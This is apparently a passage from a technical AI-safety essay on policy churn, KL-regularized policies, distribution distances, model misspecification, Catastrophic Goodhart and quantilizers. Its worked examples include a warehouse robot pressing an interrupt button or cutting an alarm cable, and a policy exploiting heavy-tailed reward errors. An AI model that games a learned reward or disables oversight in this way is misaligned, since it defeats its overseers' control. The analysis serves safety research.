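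Action gaps are often small in tasks with many steps, because the agent can undo a wrong move. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. Moving towards the goal is worth $0.99^{20}$, about 0.818. Stepping away and turning back takes 22 steps and is worth about 0.802. The gap is about 0.016, so an error of about 0.008 in each value can close it. If the wrong step led into a trap worth 0, the gap would be 0.818. Mistakes that the agent can't undo therefore tend to have large gaps, provided that they are mistakes under its objective and its value estimates reflect this.

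Safety depends on the margin, which is the gap between the best safe action and the best unsafe action. An agent can switch between two safe routes without causing harm. An agent with a large action gap makes stable choices, but it is still unsafe if its best action is harmful.

### Policy churn

As a neural network trains, the action it rates highest changes far more often than its designers expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two agents that learn to play Atari games, DoubleDQN and R2D2. Each uses a network to estimate the value of every action, and its greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers compared each network's preferred actions before and after a single update, using states from the agent's memory. Across 15 games, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and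 6% for R2D2.

DoubleDQN computes each update from only 32 recorded transitions, but one update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. Training takes about 10 million updates, so at this rate the greedy action in a typical state changes about a million times. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN algorithm, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

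They then tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. Churn remained high when they trained on a fixed set of data and when they replaced the network's moving targets with observed returns. It fell sharply when they froze enough of the network to leave only a linear function to learn. It also fell substantially under a method that widens the action gap by lowering the values of inferior actions. They hypothesize that each update to a deep network is noisy and shifts its values in all states at once, which reorders the actions where gaps are small.

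The agents played well despite this churn. Schaul and colleagues point out that very different policies can have the same value, for example when several paths lead to the same place. A steady score is therefore poor evidence of steady behaviour. Their experiments scored the games by reward alone, so they can't show how often churn would lead an agent to a harmful action.

Sometimes the reordering does lower the score. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes an agent learning a small maze with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Around the 50th update, its network began to overestimate the value of states along one wall. By the 60th, the agent had learned to avoid a room on the best route and settled on a worse route. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the best route.

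Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, show that errors in the values and changes in the policy amplify each other from one update to the next. They reduce churn by penalising changes in the network's output on a second batch of data, which improved learning on several benchmarks. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, studied agents that face a sequence of tasks and found that churn gets worse as a network loses its ability to learn new ones. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may therefore become less stable over time.

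A cruder remedy is to round the values. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) rounded them to multiples of 0.4 in its experiments, which reduced churn. Churn had also been a source of exploration, so the rate of random actions had to rise from 10% to 25% in one game and 30% in another. Rounding hides an error only if the estimate stays on the same side of a rounding boundary. Estimates of 0.59 and 0.61 round to 0.4 and 0.8, so the jump remains at the boundaries.

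### A policy that weighs its options

To remove the jump altogether, a designer can penalise the agent for departing from a base distribution $\pi_0$. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the policies are equal and positive otherwise. The agent then maximises

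$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the value and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\tau}.$$

Taking the logarithm of this formula, substituting it into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and rearranging shows that the objective equals $\tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for every policy $\pi$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

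If the base distribution gives every action the same probability, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The warehouse robot whose odds grew by a factor of $e$ with each 0.1-point lead followed this formula at a temperature of 0.1. In tasks with many steps, the same formula applies in each state, where $Q$ is the best obtainable value after subtracting future penalties. For a language model, $a$ can be a whole response and $\pi_0$ the model before training, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026).

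Researchers adopted such policies partly because estimated values contain errors. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) limits the KL divergence of each policy update, which gives an exponential weighting of the same kind. The method does not fully optimise the estimated values, so that errors in them do not mislead the agent.

With two actions worth 1.00 and 0.99, equal base probabilities and a temperature of 0.05, the agent takes the first action 55% of the time. If an error of 0.01 swaps the two values, that share falls to 45%, while a greedy agent's share would fall from 100% to 0%.

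### How far an error can move a probability

Suppose again that every value estimate is off by at most $d$. Each exponential $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$ then changes by a factor of at most $e^{d/\tau}$. The sum $Z$ also changes by at most this factor, because every term in it does. The probability of an action is one divided by the other, so

$$e^{-2d/\tau} \;\le\; \frac{\hat\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)} \;\le\; e^{2d/\tau}.$$

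The guarantee is continuous because the factor approaches 1 as $d$ shrinks. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) uses the same two steps to show that the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $2d/\tau$.

With an error of $d = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5, at a temperature of 0.5 and $e^{4}$, about 55, at a temperature of 0.05. A rare action's probability can grow by close to this factor if the agent overestimates that action's value by $d$ and underestimates all the others by $d$. A probability of 1% can then rise to 1.5% at the higher temperature and to 36% at the lower one.

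Over a run of $T$ steps, the factors multiply. The environment responds to a given sequence of actions with the same probabilities in both cases, so the probability of any run changes by a factor of at most $e^{2dT/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5, this bound is 55 after 10 steps, about 3,000 after 20 and more than $10^{17}$ after 100.

How much this matters depends on how many unlikely choices the harm requires. Suppose a single action is enough, and the agent takes it with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step. Over 100 steps the risk is 1%, and at a temperature of 0.5 the error raises it to at most 1.5%. If the harm instead requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 10%, the chance that the agent takes all ten without errors is 1 in 10 billion. At a temperature of 0.5, the error can raise this to about 3 in a billion. At a temperature of 0.05, it can raise the probability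 of each action to 86%, and the agent then completes the whole sequence about one time in five.

The error $d$ also grows with the length of the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states can misjudge values by up to 33 points out of 100. To keep this error from changing an action's probability by a factor of 1.5 or more, the temperature would have to be about 163. At that temperature, the odds of choosing an action over one worth 100 points less are only 1.8 times what they are under the base distribution, so the agent mostly copies that distribution.

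A similar problem affects bounds on how far a policy moves between updates. In *Cautious Policy Programming*, Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021) build an algorithm on such a bound for agents with both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Suppose the two weights add up to 1, the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each update has an error of at most 0.01. After many updates, the bound still allows the next update to move 99% of the probability in some state. Zhu and colleagues also note that the entropy bonus and KL penalty alone do not ensure that each update improves the policy.

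### The price

An agent that always takes the best action $a^*$ incurs a penalty of $\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a^*)}$. The regularized policy does at least as well on the penalized objective, so its expected value falls short of the maximum by at most that penalty. With $n$ actions and equal base probabilities, the loss is at most $\tau\log n$ per decision and $\tau\log n/(1-\gamma)$ over a discounted run. For ten actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the total loss is 11.5 out of a maximum return of 100 at a temperature of 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the bound exceeds 100 and so guarantees nothing.

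The agent also sometimes takes each action that its base distribution allows. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an error can't make the agent abandon the best action completely. But the agent also never completely abandons the harmful actions that the distribution allows. The table uses ten actions with equal base probabilities and a value error of 0.1. Its last column gives the chance that an agent with exact values takes a harmful action worth 1 point less than each of the other nine.

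| Temperature | Largest factor by which the error changes a probability | Largest loss per decision | Chance of the harmful action per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.12 | 1 in 4.4 billion |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.23 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.46 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1 in 68 |

A greedy agent with exact values would never take the harmful action. At a temperature of 0.5, the regularized agent has a 78% chance of taking it at least once in 100 decisions. If the action leads into a trap, the regularized agent is far more dangerous than the greedy one, even though it is the least sensitive to error of the agents in the table. Lowering the temperature reduces this risk but makes the policy more sensitive to error.

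A designer can set the temperature separately in each state. Hussing and colleagues do this to make separate training runs of the same algorithm produce agents that behave alike. They raise the temperature in proportion to the disagreement between value estimates, so that the ratio $d/\tau$ stays fixed. One run has no access to another's values, so they use the disagreement between two networks within a run instead. On 18 simulated control tasks with 10 runs each, this cut the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 with little loss of reward. The strictest settings reduced reward by about 5% with an algorithm built to cope with unfamiliar actions, and by more than 10% with a standard one. Fixed temperatures gave less reward for the same divergence.

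They also found that a higher temperature can increase the value error itself. In a one-state example, the reward had peaks at actions −2 and 2, but the training data covered only actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy settled on the peak at −2, which the data covered. At 0.15, it spread to actions outside the data, where the value network's estimates were much too high, and drifted towards those actions and away from both peaks. The bound $e^{2d/\tau}$ does not include this effect because it treats the value error $d$ as fixed.

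### Where smoothness helps safety

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that when two outputs have equal reward, a regularized policy keeps the ratio they had in the base distribution. Suppose two routes have equal reward, and staff take the one over the alarm cable in 1 run out of 1,000. A robot regularized toward staff behavior takes it at the same rate, and a small error changes that rate by a small factor. A greedy robot may cut the cable in every run.

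The warehouse that credits interrupted runs shows the benefit when there is a margin, since pressing the button there loses 4 points. Suppose staff press it in 1 run out of 10,000, and the robot chooses between the two routes at a temperature of 5. With exact values, the robot presses the button in 1 run out of 22,000. If it misjudges each route by up to 3 points, it presses in at most 1 run out of 6,700, while a greedy robot with the same errors may press every time. The robot also gives up almost no points, because staff nearly always take the best route anyway. These results depend on the staff behaving safely and the robot having an accurate record of what they do.

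Smoothness also makes safety tests more useful. Suppose a developer finds that an agent takes a harmful action in 1 of 100,000 cases. If further training changes every value by at most 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.5 the new rate is at most 1.5 in 100,000. For a greedy agent, the old test gives no such bound unless the developer also knows the margins.

But if the objective favours the harmful action, a regularized policy moves smoothly towards it. Under the raw warehouse reward, pressing the button is worth 67 points more than leaving it alone, so at the same temperature of 5 and with the same staff, the robot presses it in more than 98% of runs. Better value estimates would not help, because this calculation already uses exact values.

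The guarantee also needs a bound on the value error for every action, and harmful actions often have the least data. Hussing and colleagues' example shows how large the errors can become for such actions. If the base distribution gives an action a probability of exactly zero, no value error can make the agent take it, so a designer who can list the catastrophic actions in advance is better off excluding them than relying on the temperature.

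The formula also describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may produce a different one. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers do not always use an explicit KL penalty, although models often stay near their starting point because training stops early. In a test with 100 actions, they rewarded two groups of actions equally. Ordinary reinforcement learning with any positive penalty kept both groups. When the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen one of its correct answers, it kept only the group that the base distribution slightly favoured, however strong the penalty was. That method also rewards resemblance to the example, so the two groups no longer tie.

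## Which distance between distributions a guarantee needs

The learned imitation presses the button ten times as often as the warehouse staff, but its rate is within a tenth of a percentage point of theirs. Such a difference often matters little for a guarantee about average value, because rare events add little to an average unless their stakes are very high. A guarantee about a rare disaster needs a distance that grows when the disaster becomes ten times more likely, but several common distances barely change.

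### How much each distance allows

Let $Q$ be the trusted distribution and $P$ the agent's. Let $E$ be an event with probability $q$ under $Q$ and $p$ under $P$.

If the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is $\delta$, then by definition an event with probability $q$ under $Q$ has probability $p \le q + \delta$ under $P$. This bound is always at least $\delta$, however rare the event is under $Q$.

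The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ has the nat as its unit when the logarithm is natural. Merging all outcomes into "$E$" and "not $E$" can only lower it, so a divergence of $K$ implies

$$K \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The terms $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ add up to at least $-\ln 2$, and $-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$ is never negative. Dropping the latter and rearranging gives

$$p \;\le\; \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

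Because $q$ enters only through its logarithm, making the event far rarer under the trusted distribution tightens the limit only a little.

KL is not symmetric, and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which causes trouble when designers have to learn the trusted behaviour. The reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ averages the log ratio under the trusted distribution instead of the agent's. For a very rare event, the same merging argument gives a bound of roughly $p \le 1 - e^{-K}$, which does not depend on $q$. Reverse KL is, however, better at preserving what the trusted distribution already does. Suppose the trusted distribution comes from staff who consult a supervisor in half of all cases. With a reverse KL of 1 nat, the agent must still consult one in at least 3.5% of cases. With an ordinary KL of 0.69 nats, it can stop consulting altogether.

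The chi-squared divergence is the average, under $Q$, of the squared difference between the ratio $P/Q$ and 1. Since $P/Q - 1$ averages to zero under $Q$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$p - q = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\tfrac{P}{Q}-1\right)(\mathbf{1}_E - q)\right] \le \sqrt{\chi^2\, q(1-q)},$$

so $p \le q + \sqrt{\chi^2 q}$. The maximum ratio $M$ is the largest value of $P/Q$ over all outcomes. Adding up the outcomes in $E$ gives $p \le Mq$.

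The table shows these limits for two events, with trusted probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion.

| Distance of $P$ from $Q$ | Size | Limit on $p$ at $q = 10^{-9}$ | Limit on $p$ at $q = 10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 nat | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL | 1 nat | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 |
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |

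The KL row uses the simple formula. Solving the original inequality exactly gives 0.059 and 0.043. The first figure means that an agent within 1 nat of the trusted behaviour could cause a disaster about once in 17 runs, even if the trusted behaviour would cause it only once in a billion.

The sizes in the table are not equivalent limits. A maximum ratio of 10 is looser in KL terms, since it permits a divergence of up to $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, but it gives the tightest bound on rare events because that bound scales with $q$.

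Limiting the maximum ratio to $M$ also limits the other distances, except reverse KL. Chi-squared is at most $M-1$, KL is at most $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and total variation is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL (Pinsker's inequality). The reverse implications do not hold. For example, suppose an agent gives probability 0.001 to an event with a trusted probability of one in a billion and otherwise copies the trusted behaviour. The total variation is 0.001 and the KL is 0.013 nats, but chi-squared is 1,000 and the maximum ratio is a million.

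Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, set out the family that contains KL, chi-squared and the maximum ratio. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\tfrac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, and approaches $\ln M$ as $\alpha$ approaches infinity, where $M$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities the two distributions assign to an outcome. It never falls as $\alpha$ rises, because a higher order gives more weight to the outcomes where this ratio is largest.

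The distances also grow differently over a run. KL adds across steps, so if an agent is within 0.01 nats of the trusted policy at every step, the KL between whole runs of 100 steps is at most 1 nat. Maximum ratios, such as the factor $e^{2d/\tau}$ for a regularized policy with value errors, multiply. A ratio of 1.1 per step can reach about 13,800 over 100 steps, which could raise a one-in-a-billion risk to about 1 in 72,000.

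### Distances that measure how far things move

Unlike these measures, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how close two outcomes are to each other. It is the least average distance one must move the probability in $Q$ to turn it into $P$. For the robot arm that stops at 1.001 metres instead of 1.000, this distance is one millimetre.

On its own it gives no limit on the probability of an event. If a glass panel stands at 1.0005 metres, the trusted arm never touches it and the other arm always does. A limit is available if the trusted behaviour keeps its distance. Pair the outcomes of $P$ and $Q$ so that the average distance within a pair is $W$. When $P$'s outcome lies in $E$ and its partner lies more than $r$ away from $E$, the two are more than $r$ apart, which happens with probability at most $W/r$. So

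$$P(E) \;\le\; Q(\text{within } r \text{ of } E) + \frac{W}{r}.$$

If the trusted arm never comes within 10 centimetres of the panel, an arm with a Wasserstein error of one millimetre hits the panel at most 1% of the time.

A sequence of distributions $P_n$ converges weakly to $P$ if the average of every bounded, continuous function under $P_n$ approaches its average under $P$. Probabilities of events need not converge, because the function that is 1 inside an event and 0 outside jumps at the boundary. Kara and Yüksel (2024) note in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* that on a closed and bounded space, weak convergence is equivalent to the Wasserstein distance shrinking to zero. Bisimulation distance, under which the "playing dead" environment is almost identical to the original, builds on Wasserstein distance.

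### Models that converge while their costs do not

The choice of distance also matters for the model an agent plans with. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, studied sequences of models that approach the true environment. They showed that under weak convergence, the lowest achievable cost in the models need not approach the true lowest cost, and policies planned in the models need not approach the best performance when run in the true environment.

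In one of their counterexamples, the state is a number between −1 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state, chooses −1 or 1, and incurs a cost equal to the squared difference. The true state starts at 1 and jumps at random between −1 and 1, so the agent can always match it at zero cost. In the $n$th model, each jump lands $1/n$ short of −1 or 1. In both the models and the true environment, any state other than exactly −1 or 1 leads to 0, where the state stays and the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step. As $n$ grows, the predicted next state gets arbitrarily close to the true one from every starting point. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the lowest achievable discounted cost is about 98 in every model and 0 in the true environment. The costs differ because the environment is discontinuous, so states 1 and 0.999 have entirely different futures.

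Another of their examples has no such break. From any state, the true environment moves to state 1 and stays there. The $n$th model also predicts a move to within $1/n$ of state 1, but from the agent's starting state it never lands strictly inside that band. The planner can therefore choose any action for states inside the band, including one that costs 3 per step, and its policy will still be optimal from the starting state in every model. With that action, the agent incurs a cost of 3 at every step once it reaches state 1 in the true environment, although the best policy costs nothing.

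Kara and Yüksel prove that the lowest cost does converge under weak convergence if four conditions hold:

- The model's prediction approaches the true one even when the state and action also shift slightly as the models improve.
- The true environment and the models respond continuously to the state and action.
- The cost is bounded and continuous.
- The available actions form a closed and bounded set.

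For an agent that sees the state exactly, the planned policies also converge if each one is optimal in its model from every starting state. This condition rules out poor choices in states that are unreachable in the model. An agent with a noisy sensor does not need this condition if the distribution of its readings changes continuously, in total variation, with the state. The noise prevents the policy from acting differently in a single state than in neighbouring ones.

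Convergence in total variation at each state and action separately is not enough to remove these problems. Suppose an agent sets a dial $u$ between 0 and 1. The true next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, unless the dial is at exactly 1, which shifts the range to between 1 and 2. In the $n$th model, the range runs from $u^n$ to $u^n + 1$. For any fixed setting below 1, $u^n$ shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, so the model's error vanishes in total variation. But at the setting $e^{-1/n}$, the range always starts at $1/e$, about 0.37. Kara and Yüksel choose a cost that is lowest between 0.37 and 1.37, so the planner picks this setting. The predicted cost is 1.10 per step in every model, but the true cost is 1.42.

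In this example the agent loses nothing by its choice, because every setting below 1 is equally good in the true environment. But suppose we subtract 0.1 times the dial setting from the reward at each step. The best setting under every model is still close to 1, so the agent loses nearly 0.1 per step for no benefit. Each setting's error eventually vanishes, but the planner moves to a setting where the error has not vanished yet.

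What suffices is a uniform error. Suppose the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ over all states and actions and costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$. Kara and Yüksel's bound on the loss from planning in the wrong model is then

$$\frac{4\,c_{\max}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Their definition doubles total variation, so their formula has a 2 instead of the 4. The result is twice the planning loss that follows from the classical simulation lemma. It requires no continuity and covers agents that see only noisy observations, though the agent must start from the right belief about the initial state. Convergence without a rate holds under weaker conditions. For each state, the total variation must shrink even as the action moves towards a limit. Continuity in the action and the same conditions on costs and available actions are also required.

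In an environment with finitely many states and actions, such as the warehouse grid, all these notions of convergence coincide. The counterexamples need a continuum of states or actions.

Removing the discount makes matters worse, because the four conditions no longer ensure that costs converge. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) gives an example where the true state stays at 0, while in the $n$th model it drifts by $1/n$ at each step. The cost is the distance from 0, capped at 1. All four conditions hold, but the long-run average cost is 0 in the true environment and 1 in every model. With a drift of one ten-thousandth per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted cost is only about 1 point out of 100, because the large costs come late and are heavily discounted. The paper shows that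 average costs do converge under further conditions, mainly that the process settles into a stable long-run pattern under every policy.

### What data can establish

Weak convergence matters in practice because it is the kind of convergence that ordinary data provide. Suppose engineers time a robot's journey 10,000 times and build a model that gives each recorded time a probability of 1 in 10,000. In the model, the journey takes one of the recorded times with probability 1. If journey times vary continuously, the true probability is 0, because a new journey will almost surely differ from every recorded one in some decimal place. The total variation distance is therefore 1, however many journeys the engineers record. The distribution of recorded times still converges weakly to the true distribution as the number of journeys grows. For times spread evenly over one minute, the expected Wasserstein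 distance is about 2 seconds after 100 journeys and 0.2 seconds after 10,000.

Kara and Yüksel apply this to learned models. If the states and actions are finite and every state-action pair keeps appearing in the training data, the learned model converges in total variation, and the costs and policies converge too. In a continuous environment, engineers who know that the random disturbances have a smooth density can use an estimator that smooths the data and converges in total variation. Otherwise they have to rely on the conditions for weak convergence.

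Those results typically come without a rate, as *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) points out, so they do not show how much data is enough. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, obtain a rate for agents that see the state. If the optimal cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and the model's next-state distribution is within a Wasserstein distance $W$ of the true one everywhere, the lowest costs under the model and the true system differ by at most $\gamma L W/(1-\gamma)$, plus a term for errors in the cost function. They give a similar bound on the loss of the planned policy.

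The constant $L$ can be estimated from the environment. If moving the state by one unit changes the immediate cost by at most $L_c$ and the next state by at most $L_T$ units, then $L \le L_c + \gamma L_T L$, which gives $L \le L_c/(1-\gamma L_T)$ when $\gamma L_T < 1$. For a robot arm with $L_c = 1$ per metre, $L_T = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, $L$ is at most 100 per metre. A model error of one millimetre then changes the lowest cost by at most 9.9 points out of 100, whereas total variation gives no useful limit. If each step magnifies small differences by 1% ($L_T = 1.01$), the bound on $L$ rises to 10,000 and the limit on the change rises to 990 points, which is useless because the cost cannot exceed 100.

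Planning for the worst case can also make the value function smoother. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) considers an agent that plans against the worst model within some Wasserstein distance of its estimate. For any positive distance, and under regularity conditions on the environment, the resulting value function is locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded near every state. The ordinary value function of the same environment may lack this property. However, the worst-case value function may be far more pessimistic than the estimated model.

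### Small divergence, large reward

Rare events also matter to averages when their rewards are extreme. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from human judgements. It commonly includes a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, where developers hope that errors in the learned reward stay small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit cannot ensure this if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. In that case, for any gain in average reward and any nonzero KL limit, some policy achieves that gain within the limit.

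The proof builds such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$, because a reward above $t$ now has probability $c/t$. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the original probability of a reward above $t$. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. For example, if $q_t = t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1 and $c = 10$, the bound is $30\ln(t)/t$. At $t = 1000$, the average reward rises by at least about 10 while the KL divergence is at most about 0.2.

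| Threshold $t$ | Original chance | New chance | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

If the extreme rewards are errors, the whole gain is worthless, and the policy is otherwise almost indistinguishable from the starting model. With light tails, the gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does, so this can't happen.

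In the table, chi-squared rises as KL falls, so a limit on chi-squared would have excluded these policies. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for events shows that the gain in average reward is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 \times \text{variance}}$. The variance here is 0.75, so a chi-squared of 1 limits the gain to 0.87.

In reply to Kwa and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in learned reward for tails that fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$, even when $\theta$ is below 1 and the tail is therefore heavy. They prove a similar result for best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This selection can make no response more than $n$ times as likely, so its maximum ratio is at most $n$. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that search for high-scoring text, higher-order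 Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of the learned reward. The learned reward also agreed better with a separate reference reward than it did under a KL penalty.

Their assumption excludes tails that fall like a power of $t$, as in the table above. A limit on chi-squared still works for the tail in the table because its variance is finite, but it fails for a tail of $t^{-1.5}$, whose variance is infinite. For that tail, raising the chance of a reward above one million from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 increases the average reward by about 30 points, with a chi-squared of only 0.1. A limit of $M$ on the maximum ratio still works, because it keeps the average of a nonnegative reward to at most $M$ times its original value. All these limits apply to the learned reward, so they cap how much the agent can exploit errors but don't guarantee that the responses improve.

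Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails when they scored 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked roughly normal. Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They could not search all possible texts, and they do not claim that training would find harmful low-KL policies where these exist. They suggest light-tailed or bounded rewards as a safeguard, but note that clipping can remove the incentive to avoid huge losses, for example in a trading agent whose profits are clipped.

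Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, but only if the error is independent of quality. They think real reward models violate this condition, because earlier experiments found that optimizing small reward models too hard made the responses worse. In one of their examples, the error is normally distributed for responses of middling quality and zero for all others. If the error varies more widely than quality, nearly all the highest rewards go to middling responses.

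## Quantilizers and KL limits when the trusted behaviour is learned

The limits on rare events hold when the designer measures the agent's distance from the trusted behaviour itself. In practice the designer has only a model of that behaviour, learned from records of what people did. These records contain few examples of rare actions and none of the actions people always avoid, so the model is least reliable about the events that a safety limit has to keep rare. An agent that pursues a reward while staying close to the model may therefore take harmful actions that the same limit on distance from people's actual behaviour would exclude.

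### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution, such as the available actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). An agent that always takes the highest-scoring trade might crash the stock market if its score ignores crashes. A quantilizer is less likely to cause a crash because it mostly picks among trades that people would plausibly make.

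Let $B(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and let $q$ now stand for the fraction. The quantilizer sorts the actions by score and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then divides each of these probabilities by $q$ so that they sum to 1. If the last action overshoots, only the part needed to reach $q$ counts. Every action's new probability $P(a)$ is therefore at most $B(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

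$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] = \sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B[c]}{q}.$$

If the base causes a disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful. No agent that satisfies the bound for every possible harm can score higher on average. Such an agent cannot give any action more probability than $B(a)/q$, and the quantilizer already gives the best actions that much.

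The bound is tight when the harmful action scores highest, as pressing the button does under the raw warehouse reward. If staff press it in 1 in 10,000 runs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ presses it in 1 in 100 runs, and one with $q = 0.0001$ presses it in every run.

The guarantee also requires that harm is never negative, because hidden benefits can mask hidden costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an agent's true performance into the score it can see and a hidden part. If the hidden part only ever lowers performance, and lowers the demonstrators' by $k$ points on average, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its visible score minus $k/q$. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. For example, if half of the staff's habits have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points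 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000, these cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ may keep only the costly half.

### When the base is a copy

Now let the quantilizer sample from a learned base $\hat B$. If the copy makes no action more than twice as likely as the trusted base does, the harm bound doubles. If instead the total variation distance between the two is at most $\delta$, an event $E$ has probability at most $B(E) + \delta$ under the copy, and so

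$$P(E) \le \frac{B(E)+\delta}{q}.$$

The guarantee weakens continuously as the copy's error grows, but it multiplies that error by $1/q$. The table uses $q = 0.01$ and a disaster that has a one-in-a-million probability under the trusted behaviour.

| Error in the learned base | Limit on the disaster under the copy | Limit on the disaster under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
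| No probability more than doubled | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Total variation 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Total variation 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Total variation 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

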